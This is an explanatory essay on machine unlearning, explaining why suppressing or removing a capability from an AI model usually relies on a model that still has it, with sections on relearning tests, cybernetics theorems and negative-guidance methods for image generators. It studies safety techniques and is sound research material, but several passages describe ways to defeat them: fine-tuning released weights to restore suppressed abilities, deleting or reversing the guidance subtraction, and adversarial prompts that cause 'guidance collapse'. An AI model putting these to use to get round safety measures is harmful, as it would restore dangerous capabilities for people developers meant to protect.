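# Why removing a capability from an AI model usually requires a model that still has it

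## What it means for a model to have, hide or lose a capability

Large AI models learn from so much text and so many pictures that they acquire abilities their developers didn't intend. A chatbot meant for homework may also be able to explain how to culture a pathogen, and an image generator meant for illustrators may also produce pornography. Developers have tried many ways to remove such an ability, the *target capability*, and a research field called machine unlearning studies the problem. Many of the methods use a model that has the ability in order to remove it. Whether they need such a model depends partly on what it means for a model to have an ability and what counts as losing it.

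### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a passage, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The predictions depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the model on real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The numbers the model computes between input and output are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next.

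Many image generators learn differently. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train a network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and a caption, and subtract its estimate of the noise step by step until a picture appears.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a vast and mixed body of data. Fine-tuning is a much shorter phase that adjusts the same weights on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of helpful answers or of refusals. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training brings them out in a form people can use. *Elicitation* is any effort to bring out a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools or further training. If Rathi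 and Radford are right, a model that learns to refuse in fine-tuning usually keeps the underlying ability it gained in pretraining, and elicitation may still bring that ability out.

### Capability, knowledge and disposition

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, gives a workable definition of a capability. Researchers score a model's responses across a range of queries and prompt wordings, then average the scores. The model has the capability if the average is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. A single response isn't enough to judge by, because the model may have guessed or memorised a right answer, and it can fail once at something it can usually do. The paper also distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which need explicit training.

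A capability may rest partly on knowledge. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) use a minimal sense of the word, in which a system knows something if it has encoded it in a way that lets it reproduce it or act on it under suitable conditions. Knowledge in this sense need not involve belief or understanding. They add that a neural network spreads what it encodes in intricate patterns over its weights. Its medical knowledge, for example, is therefore not stored in a separate place that could simply be deleted.

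A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in some way, as opposed to the knowledge or skill needed to do something. Three examples show how disposition, knowledge and skill can combine in different ways.

Rathi and Radford use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous expertise, because the models they could afford to train are too small to show dangerous capabilities. Medicine is largely knowledge, and a model can't reason its way to which two drugs interact badly if nothing in its training data bears on the question. A chatbot's readiness to answer medical questions is a disposition, and fine-tuning can reverse it without removing the model's knowledge of pharmacology.

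Abusive text depends more on a model's propensity than on its knowledge. Nearly any model trained on ordinary web pages can write insults, because its training data contains plenty of them and writing one takes no expertise. An abusive chatbot differs from a polite one mainly in how readily it produces abuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to suggest why filtering training data gave durable protection against unwanted biological knowledge in its own experiments but had worked poorly in other groups' experiments on toxic text. The paper conjectures that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge.

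Finding flaws in software is harder to classify because it takes both knowledge and skill. Part of it is knowing things such as common programming errors. Much of the rest is skill at reading code closely and working out what a program will do with an input its author did not foresee, and a programmer needs the same skill to repair the flaw. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) observes that general capabilities may arise from many different training examples, rather than from a natural subset of the data. The paper's example is detecting edges in images, but finding software flaws seems similar. It is hard to imagine a set of documents that could be left out of training to make a model very bad at finding bugs but still good at programming.

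### Suppression, removal and prevention

*Suppression* stops a capability from showing in a model's behaviour, but what supports the capability stays in the model. *Removal* leaves the model no better at the target task than a model that never learned it, even when someone tries to restore the capability. *Prevention* means training a model so that it never acquires the capability.

Aslam and colleagues describe a clear instance of suppression. Users of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes program code, found that it could reproduce public code almost word for word. The company added a filter that blocks exact matches but did not retrain the underlying model, which kept the patterns it had learned. Their example of prevention is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose early versions were trained on a web-scraped collection with many explicit pictures. Its maker, Stability AI, filtered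 the collection and trained version 2.0 from scratch, which made explicit images harder to generate, though not impossible. Stability AI left the works of protesting artists in the training data, so version 2.0 offered them no such protection. Copies of the old version still circulate, unaffected by the new one.

Much of the unlearning literature aims at removal but rarely achieves it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks the outcomes from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, the model only stops producing the unwanted output under standard prompts. In a stronger outcome, the internal traces of the knowledge are fainter but still allow partial recovery. The strongest is true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker who has the weights. The survey places most gradient-based methods, which train the weights against examples of the target, at the weakest level.

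Suppose a model that used to answer medical questions now answers none, however a user words them. After brief fine-tuning on a few hundred medical questions, it again answers every one it could before, including thousands that were not in the fine-tuning data. The test in *The Master Key Hypothesis* classifies the capability as absent before the fine-tuning, since only training brought it back. That seems wrong, because a few hundred questions can hardly contain the answers to thousands of unrelated ones. Most of those answers must have survived in the weights.

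But quick recovery alone does not prove that the capability was only suppressed, because a capable model might work out some medicine from biology or just learn the exam's format. To tell the difference, researchers give the same short training to a *reference model*, here one that never saw medical text. If the treated model recovers and the reference model still fails, the treatment only suppressed the capability, but if both improve alike, the treatment removed it. These trials are called relearning tests, and they have practical difficulties.

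The difference between suppressing a capability and removing it may sometimes not matter if users can never retrain the model. A company that serves a model through its own website controls the filters and the weights, so suppression may be all it needs. But once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them. Aslam and colleagues add a moral objection that holds even if the filters are perfect. Citizens whose movements the state has recorded may fairly complain that it has the records at all, whatever it promises about their use.

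### Capability control and alignment

Developers commonly treat controlling dangerous abilities as part of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for separating the two goals. Alignment depends on context, because an answer that is appropriate in a classroom may not be appropriate elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control, as they define it, sets limits that hold in every context and under deliberate attack. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be forbidden no matter who asked for it. Developers can impose such limits on the training data, on the weights and activations, or on the system around the model through filters and restricted access to tools. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend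 using all of these together because each has different weaknesses.

They consider two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no separate limits. They reply that clever reframing can still manipulate anything sensitive to context. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too spread out and interconnected for anyone to cut out a hazardous part without damaging general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to elicit still protects against attackers with ordinary resources. This is a sensible security goal, but a lower one than removal. Until recovering the capability takes as much work as learning it from scratch, it has been strongly suppressed rather than removed.

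### Unlearning as equivalence to a retrained model

Machine unlearning began with privacy. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Search engines could easily comply by deleting links from an index (Liu, 2024, *Machine Unlearning in 2024*), but a trained network has no such entries to delete. Researchers therefore defined successful deletion by comparing the model with one trained without the data.

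The definition runs as follows. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the *forget set*, the part whose influence should go. What remains, *D* ∖ *F*, is the *retain set*. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so a training procedure yields a probability distribution over models instead of one fixed result. An unlearning method takes a model trained on *D* and returns an altered one. The method is exact if its results have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on *D* ∖ *F*. It is approximate if the two distributions lie within a stated distance of each other. A common version, borrowed from the theory of data privacy, requires for every set *S* of possible models that

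Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart, and at zero the unlearning is exact. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress, agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet the exact standard, and a refusal alone does not establish removal.

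Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, but it is very expensive for a large model. Liu describes a cheaper scheme that splits the data into *N* parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. Each deletion then requires retraining only one of these models, at roughly 1/*N* of the cost. But large models benefit from training on all their data together, so most methods for them alter the trained weights and aim to approximate the retrained model.

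Unlearning studies often don't check whether the model matches one retrained without the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on language models overuses the term "unlearning", applying it to goals much weaker than this equivalence. They find it used for methods that make certain outputs less likely, scramble internal activations, overwrite facts, train refusals or filter responses. These methods are usually judged successful if the model fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a test, although a retrained model might have given a partly correct answer. WMDP, a benchmark of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, counts lower accuracy as success and has no retrained model for comparison. Another benchmark, TOFU, includes one, but several later papers use its questions without making the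 comparison.

Under this definition, a model that unlearns data must also lose any general skill it gained only from that data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and must later make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses the original problems may seem to have unlearned the solutions, yet it may have kept the general improvement in mathematics that they gave it. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, the unlearned model must lack it too. Similarly, a model that unlearned its medical texts would lose any biology or statistics it had learned only from those texts. A method designed to keep such useful by-products may be excellent engineering, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning.

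They accept that retraining a leading model is rarely feasible, and ask researchers to name the best available substitute and say what it approximates. A substitute can mislead, however, if it already has the capability it is meant to lack. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested whether amplifying particular internal features could restore supposedly forgotten categories. Restoration was high even in models retrained without the forgotten data, because those models had started from a pretrained checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and inherited its features.

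A larger problem for safety is that the forget set may not include everything that teaches the ability. A developer might delete a hundred documents on nerve agents, retrain from scratch, and find that the new model still explains nerve agents because it learned about them from other pages. This would satisfy the definition without making the model safer. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call this kind of deletion "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for matching a model that never saw *any* example of the concept, and treat the forget set as only a sample of those examples. Yoon and colleagues would instead use "unlearning" for removing the influence of only the listed data. Both groups agree that deleting listed data and deleting an ability are different tasks. Removal, as defined above, is a task of the second kind, though it compares what models can do under elicitation and does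 not require their weights to match. For an ability like flaw-finding, which has no natural set of training examples, even the reference model is hard to specify.

Developers who cannot retrain a model need another way to specify what a method should act against. Four families of methods get this information from a model. Negative guidance subtracts what a model would produce for an unwanted concept. In self-critique, a model judges and revises harmful text. In model-written testing, a model writes prompts that expose harmful behaviour. Methods in the last family read or alter directions inside the network, which are patterns of activation that track harm. In each family, the knowledge of what to avoid comes from a *source model*, which may be the treated model, a copy of it or another model. Together, these families raise the question of whether a method can remove a capability from one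 model without relying on a model that still has it.

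## The argument that suppressing something requires knowing it

The idea that a safety method needs a model with the target capability rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A selective method, one that takes away the target capability and leaves the rest, must separate the target from everything else.
2. Separating the target from everything else takes information about the target.
3. The cheapest place to get that information is a model that has learned the target.
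4. A model that can recognise the target can usually also produce it.

If all four hold, selective suppression usually runs through a model that has the capability.

Some of the argument's premises are more secure than others. The premise that a selective method must tell its target apart from other things, and needs information to do so, is close to a logical truth. The premise that a capable model provides this information with the fewest resources could become false if other sources became more efficient. The step from recognising the target to being able to produce it is an empirical generalisation, and is the most open to doubt.

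### Selecting takes information

To remove a model's knowledge of medicine selectively, a method has to damage that knowledge more than it damages, for example, the model's knowledge of cooking. Something therefore has to determine which knowledge is which.

Imagine a model with *N* capabilities, one of which is the target, and a developer who has no idea which one. Whatever the developer does to the model damages each capability by some amount, from *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. If every capability is equally likely to be the target, the expected damage to the target is

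(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*,

which is simply the average damage to all of them. The developer can increase it only by doing more damage overall.

*Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, states that the available information limits how far anyone can narrow a set of options to the right one. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely capabilities takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the list is agreed in advance, a name such as "nerve agents" supplies those 10 bits. To remove that capability from a neural network, however, something must also connect the name to particular texts, activations or weights, which usually takes much more information than the name contains.

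Unselective methods are a useful test of this argument because they require no knowledge of the target, but they remove it only by removing the model's other capabilities too. A developer can set randomly chosen weights to zero until the model can no longer explain nerve agents, but by then it will probably have stopped writing grammatical sentences. Leaving the model untrained is even more effective, because a network with random weights can't explain anything.

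A developer who relies on luck to remove a particular capability still needs information about it. Suppose the developer makes a million randomly damaged copies of the model and keeps one that fails on nerve agents but still does well at other tasks. The damage was random, but the developer used a test to choose the copy, and whoever wrote the test had information about the target. Or suppose that compressing a model happens to destroy rare knowledge before common knowledge. A developer who relied on this would be using the information that the target is rare.

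Between these extremes, a developer can make do with less information about what is dangerous by excluding more harmless material. To keep a model from learning about nerve agents, for example, a developer could leave all of chemistry out of its training data. The developer would only need to recognise chemistry, which is much easier than recognising the dangerous parts of it, but would also exclude fertilisers and much of pharmacology.

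### Where the information comes from

For some targets, the information needed can come from a list instead of a model. GitHub Copilot's filter against copied code only has to compare Copilot's output with stored public code, so it doesn't need to be able to program.

Other targets are hard to list. Nudity can appear in a photograph, a cartoon or a marble statue, and nobody knows how to write a rule about pixels that covers them all. An image generator trained on captioned pictures has already learned which patterns go with the word "nudity", and a developer can use that knowledge by running the model. Human experts could often supply the same information, but slowly. A chemist who judged a million web pages at one minute each would need more than eight years of full-time work.

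The model is cheap to use only because someone has already paid to train it. The claim about cost is therefore most convincing for developers who want to change a capable model they already have. Developers who have not yet trained one may find it cheaper to filter the training data with a list of keywords or a small classifier.

The step from recognising to producing has some support in how language models work. Such a model gives a probability *p*(*x* | *c*) to any passage *x* that follows a description *c*, such as "instructions for making a nerve agent". Sampling from those probabilities produces passages that fit the description, at least if the model has learned it well. The same probabilities also help to recognise such passages, by Bayes' rule:

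*p*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *c*) *p*(*c*) / *p*(*x*).

But this shows how to get a recogniser from a producer, and the argument needs to get a producer from a recogniser. A classifier that supplies only *p*(*c* | *x*) can judge a passage it is given, as a simple spam filter can recognise spam without being able to write any. To produce a passage with the classifier, someone would have to generate candidates and keep those it accepts, which takes a billion attempts on average if one candidate in a billion qualifies. If being able to recognise some target doesn't make it possible to produce it, the rest of the argument shows only that suppression usually relies on something that can recognise the target, which might be harmless.

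### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker theorem than its title suggests. The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"* (2021), a short note on its relevance to AI, people usually take it as a strong argument that AI needs techniques based on models of the environment. Applied to safety, the title suggests that anything that keeps a harmful ability in check must contain a model of that ability. The theorem might therefore seem to prove the argument in this section, which otherwise rests only on generalisations.

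In their set-up, a system is in some state *s*, which occurs with a fixed probability. A regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The movements of the bird and the gun belong to the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

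H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes less predictable. The best regulators are those that make the entropy as small as possible.

The theorem is that the simplest of these best regulators never responds in two different ways to the same state. Harwood (2024) shows why with an example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Suppose the system has three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always brings about outcome *z*₁. In the third, it tosses a fair coin to choose between a response that leads to *z*₁ and one that leads to *z*₃. Then *z*₁ has probability 5/6 and *z*₃ 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always brings about *z*₁ instead, the entropy falls to zero.

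In general, if a regulator randomises between responses that have different outcomes, shifting some probability towards the likelier outcome lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still randomise between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, a function *h* assigns one response to each state, and this is all they mean when they call the regulator a model of the system.

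Critics have found this a strange use of the word "model". Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copied the state it received would qualify, however complex the system was. The proof also gives the regulator perfect information about the state, so it doesn't need to infer it. Harwood adds that a regulator can qualify even if it makes the same response to every state. The theorem also judges a regulator by whether it keeps the entropy of the outcome low, even if the outcome is bad, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would count as a good regulator.

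These criticisms matter for a chatbot that refuses every question. Here the state is the user's question, the response is the chatbot's reply, and the outcome is whether the user gets harmful help. The reply is always the same, so the outcome never varies and its entropy is zero. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the chatbot is a model of its users' questions, though it uses no information about them. A chatbot that somehow gave harmful help every time would be an equally good regulator, because its outcome would also have zero entropy.

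Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the proof leaves out good regulators that are unnecessarily complex, and prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They count some joint states of an agent and its environment as good, and call the agent a good regulator if there is a set of these states that the pair never leaves after starting inside it. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany it in the set. Because the pair never leaves the set, a belief that starts out true remains true as the agent acts and senses. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment.

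The model may be trivial, though. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it. The observer would attribute a much richer model to a detective who rules out suspects one at a time. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators have to build a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that inference and stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

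Wentworth describes conditions under which an optimal regulator really must store a model. The regulator receives information in stages and must store as little of it as possible, and later information determines which of a wide variety of tasks it must perform. Under these conditions, it must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed so far.

Even a regulator with a model of this kind may be unable to do what the system does. The hunter has to anticipate the pheasant's path but can't fly. But a model that can predict text in full detail can also write it, so a regulator that must predict a chemist's next sentence this way needs a model that can write that sentence. A filter that only has to separate harmful answers from harmless ones doesn't face the variety of tasks that Wentworth requires, so the theorem gives no reason to think it must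 predict text in such detail.

### The law of requisite variety

An older result, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, each row leads to a different outcome.

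To get the same outcome in two rows, the regulator must use a different column for each. With *c* columns, a single outcome can therefore cover at most *c* rows, and a table with *r* rows must leave at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Six disturbances and three responses, for example, leave at least two. Ashby uses "variety" for the number of possibilities, and if *V* is its logarithm, the result becomes

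*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and lighting needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make the negatives uniform. The law is a mathematical fact about tables that match disturbances and responses to outcomes, so no experiment could refute it, but it applies only where the real situation resembles such a table.

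A popular, stronger version of the law requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this as a general rule in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web entry. Some disturbances die out without any response, so the inequality needs a further constant subtracted from its right-hand side to account for this buffering. Their example is a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment although it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements.

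Refusals also break the assumption about columns, because one refusal gives the same harmless outcome for many different harmful requests. A filter can therefore manage with two responses, passing an answer or blocking it. Ashby shows that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows, so the filter can't block harmful answers selectively without information about which ones are harmful. This supports the premise that selection takes information, but not the step from recognising to producing, because the law concerns how many responses a regulator has and doesn't require them to resemble the disturbances.

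### The comparison with thought suppression

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) summarises the psychologist Daniel Wegner's explanation, ironic process theory. One mental process consciously looks for something else to think about, while another automatically watches for the forbidden thought and so has to keep it in mind. Under stress or during a demanding task, the search for distractions falters but the monitoring continues, and the thought intrudes. The monitor resembles a safety method that relies on what it suppresses. The analogy is limited because a developer can put the monitor in a separate system, while a person must monitor with the same mind that is trying to avoid the thought, and noticing a thought of a white bear is hardly different from having one.

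The theory also predicts a rebound, in which the thought returns more often once people stop suppressing it. The evidence for this is rather weak. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) found a small to moderate rebound across controlled studies. Wang and colleagues pooled 31 studies that compared people told to suppress a thought with people told to concentrate on it, and found an average rebound of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they could not distinguish the rebound from zero, though they caution that the correction is less precise when results vary widely. During suppression itself, people had the thought less than the comparison group, by 1.38 standard deviations, if they had no competing task, but more, by 0.34, if they had one.

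### When a method depends on a capable model

A safety method can depend on a capable model when developers build the method, while the treated model runs, or when someone checks the result.

As an example of dependence during building, suppose a developer has a capable model write thousands of questions about nerve agents, then trains a different model to refuse them. After training, the developer can delete the model that wrote the questions, and the refusals will still work. The trained model may still know about nerve agents, but the method no longer uses any model's knowledge of them.

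An image generator that avoids nudity by subtracting what it would draw for "nudity" must still be able to draw it, because the software needs that output at each step. Anyone who obtains the weights also obtains this ability and can leave out the subtraction.

Checking that a capability is gone creates a need for a model that still has it, even when the removal method didn't use one. To show that a model knows no medicine, a developer needs medical questions with correct answers. The developer also needs evidence that a model with medical knowledge would pass, because any model may fail a badly written exam. The obvious way to get this evidence is to give the exam to a reference model that has the knowledge. This applies even if the developer kept medical texts out of the training data using only a list of keywords. But the reference model can stay on the developer's own computers, and users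 of the treated model never need access to it.

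## Subtracting the unwanted output

Negative guidance is a safety method that relies particularly directly on the capability it targets, because the unwanted output it subtracts usually comes from the treated model itself.

### How guidance steers a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it gradually. At each step, a network estimates the noise and the software subtracts part of that estimate. This takes many steps, often about fifty, because estimating all the noise at once is extremely hard. The prompt is one of the network's inputs, so changing the prompt changes the estimate and the resulting picture.

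Negative guidance grew out of a technique for making pictures fit their prompts more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly left out the label for some of their training pictures, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with a label and without one. Let ε(*z*, *p*) be the estimate for a picture *z* with the prompt *p*, and ε(*z*) the estimate with no prompt. The software then uses

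ε(*z*) + *s* [ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*)].

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the estimate. With *s* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted estimate. A larger *s* exaggerates the prompt's influence, so the pictures fit the prompt better but vary less. A common value is 7.5.

The name "classifier-free" distinguishes the method from an older one, in which developers trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures and used it to push each picture towards the right label. Ho and Salimans showed that the bracket can replace the classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *z* fits *p* is proportional to *p*(*z* | *p*) / *p*(*z*), and the bracket estimates, up to a scaling factor, how to change *z* to raise the logarithm of that ratio. The result is only approximate, because the network's estimates need not match any real classifier exactly.

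This classifier made from a generator also works better in practice than a separate one. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that an ordinary classifier can ignore most of a picture and still label it correctly, whereas a generator has to account for the whole picture. A nudity classifier might need only a patch of skin. Steering a picture away from nudity without spoiling it requires information about everything that would have to change, and a generator that can draw nudity has that information.

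### Safe Latent Diffusion

Asking an image generator to leave something out rarely works. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024), Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw a mustache when given the prompt "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache". *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found the same for instructions to forget a concept, which hardly change how the text encoder represents the prompt. Image generators therefore often accept a second, negative prompt, in this case "a mustache", and steer the image away from it.

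Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, turned this into a safety method. They wrote one fixed negative prompt *n*, a list that runs from "hate, harassment, violence" to "cruelty" and includes nudity, and changed the guidance formula to

ε(*z*) + *s* [ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*) − μ (ε(*z*, *n*) − ε(*z*))].

At each step, the software runs the same network once with the user's prompt, once with the negative prompt and once with no prompt. The weight μ can vary across the picture, and is zero wherever the user's prompt is not leading towards the unwanted material.

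A simplified example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the output has only two components, content and harm, measured from the unprompted estimate. The user's prompt shifts the output by (1, 0.6), so it brings some harm along with the content. The negative prompt shifts it by (0, 0.9). With a weight of 7.5 on the prompt and 5 on the negative prompt (which means μ = 2/3), the result is

7.5 × (1, 0.6) − 5 × (0, 0.9) = (7.5, 4.5) − (0, 4.5) = (7.5, 0).

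The content survives and the harm cancels. Now suppose the model no longer responds to the negative prompt. The subtracted term is zero, and the result is

7.5 × (1, 0.6) − 5 × (0, 0) = (7.5, 4.5).

If someone trained a model to ignore the word "nudity" but other wordings still led to nude pictures, all the harm would remain.

Schramowski and colleagues tested their method on 4,703 prompts written by real users that seemed likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Only 1.5 per cent of the prompts contained toxic language, so a filter for bad words would have caught few of them. Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 39 per cent of the time. An ordinary negative prompt reduced this to 18 per cent, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 9 per cent. The true figure may be below 9 per cent, because the detectors wrongly flag harmless pictures at about that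 rate.

Schramowski and colleagues state that the method would be impossible if the model had not learned about inappropriate material in pretraining, so they advise against removing all such pictures from the training data. They also point out that someone could reverse the direction of the guidance to build a generator of mostly inappropriate pictures.

### Deciding when and how much to subtract

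A fixed weight causes problems when the prompt is harmless. If the prompt in the example shifted the output by (1, 0), the same subtraction would give (7.5, −4.5), pushing the output strongly away from content that would not have appeared anyway. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, describe a dilemma in which too much subtraction distorts harmless pictures, but too little fails against attackers who choose their prompts to bring out the forbidden material.

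Koulischer and colleagues let the weight depend on *q*, the estimated probability that the emerging picture contains the unwanted concept:

weight = λ₀ × *q* / (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.01 the weight is about a hundredth of λ₀, and at *q* = 0.9 it is nine times λ₀. Their basic algorithm gets *q* by comparing two generators, a general one and one trained separately to draw the class the algorithm is meant to avoid. Choi and colleagues object that the weight becomes unstable as *q* approaches 1, and that *q* is hard to define for open-ended prompts because "everything except nudity" is not a coherent class of pictures.

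Their own method measures the concept's presence from the treated model's noise estimates. Leaving aside its weights for different steps and its look ahead to the finished picture, the score is

‖ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*)‖² − ‖ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*, *n*)‖².

The score is high when the prompt has a strong effect and the result is close to what the negative prompt would give. In the two-component example, the harmful prompt scores 1.36 − 1.09 = 0.27 and the harmless one scores 1 − 1.81 = −0.81. The software subtracts only if the score exceeds a threshold, and then in proportion to the excess. But in a model that no longer responds to the negative prompt, ε(*z*, *n*) equals ε(*z*) and every prompt scores zero, so the software can no longer use the model to detect the concept or subtract it.

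Attackers can exploit a different weakness in ordinary negative prompting, which often puts the negative prompt in place of the empty one, giving ε(*z*, *n*) + *s* [ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*, *n*)]. If an attacker finds a prompt whose estimate matches that of the negative prompt, the bracketed difference becomes zero, leaving ε(*z*, *n*), and the software draws what it was supposed to avoid. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls this guidance collapse. It found that the two estimates were closer for adversarial prompts than for harmless ones throughout denoising. Its remedy starts from ε(*z*) instead, so that a collapse produces an unprompted picture. When the estimates are close, the remedy also steers the picture slightly towards that outcome.

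Other recent work makes the subtraction more precise. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) subtracts only the part of the negative signal that does not overlap with what the user asked for. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) divide a broad concept such as sexual content into narrower ones, locate each in the picture, and replace it with a safe counterpart, such as a clothed person for a naked body. They use example pictures to help find the regions, but the model being treated still computes both the harmful direction to subtract and the safe one to add.

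The signal can come from a model that cannot draw the target. Choi and colleagues mention a 2025 method that uses a separate, pretrained classifier to evaluate the picture as it forms. They rejected it because it takes more computation, not because it fails. Image guidance therefore doesn't require the generator's own knowledge, though using that knowledge affects the amount of computation and the quality of the results.

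### Erased Stable Diffusion

Negative guidance can also serve as a teacher. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted to publish a model's weights without leaving users a subtraction they could switch off. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, trains a model to give the negatively guided output by itself. It needs only the name of the concept, and works as follows:

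1. Copy the original model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen, and training will change the other, the student.
2. Have the student partly denoise a picture with the unwanted concept *c*, such as "nudity", as its prompt. Call the unfinished picture *x*.
3. Run the teacher twice on *x*, once with the prompt *c* and once with no prompt.
4. Combine the teacher's two estimates into a target, ε\*(*x*) − η [ε\*(*x*, *c*) − ε\*(*x*)], where the asterisks mark the teacher's estimates and η sets the strength.
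5. Adjust the student so that its own estimate for the prompt *c* moves closer to the target.
6. Repeat for 1,000 updates.

The target is meant to make a picture less likely the more the teacher associates it with *c*. The student's probability for a picture *x* should be proportional to *P*\*(*x*) / *P*\*(*c* | *x*)^η. Bayes' rule turns this into the formula in step 4.

During training, the teacher must respond to *c*, or the bracket in step 4 is zero and the student has nothing to learn from. After training, the student runs alone and the developer can delete the teacher. Safe Latent Diffusion, by contrast, needs a capable model for every picture it generates.

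Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 prompts through each model and counted pictures with exposed body parts. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 and the edited model 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, produced 417. In this comparison, editing that used the model's knowledge worked better than filtering meant to keep that knowledge out, though the filtering was evidently incomplete.

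Stronger guidance erased more of the unwanted output but did more damage to other pictures. With η = 1, the edited model produced 83 per cent fewer nude pictures, and a classifier's accuracy on its pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7 per cent. With η = 10, nude pictures fell by 92 per cent and the classifier's accuracy by 34 per cent. Erasure could also be superficial. A model trained to forget churches stopped drawing crosses but often still drew churches, and the classifier recognised 54 per cent of its church pictures, down from 74 per cent before the training.

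Gandikota and colleagues say that their method removes a concept permanently, so that even a user with the weights cannot bypass the removal. The training cannot guarantee this, because step 5 changes the student's response to a particular prompt and the procedure does not check every other route to the same pictures. For artists' styles, they altered only the weights through which the prompt acts, so that the style would disappear mainly when a user named the artist. For nudity, they altered the other weights, to make the effect less dependent on wording. Whether either change counts as removal depends on tests for leftover knowledge, which a later section describes.

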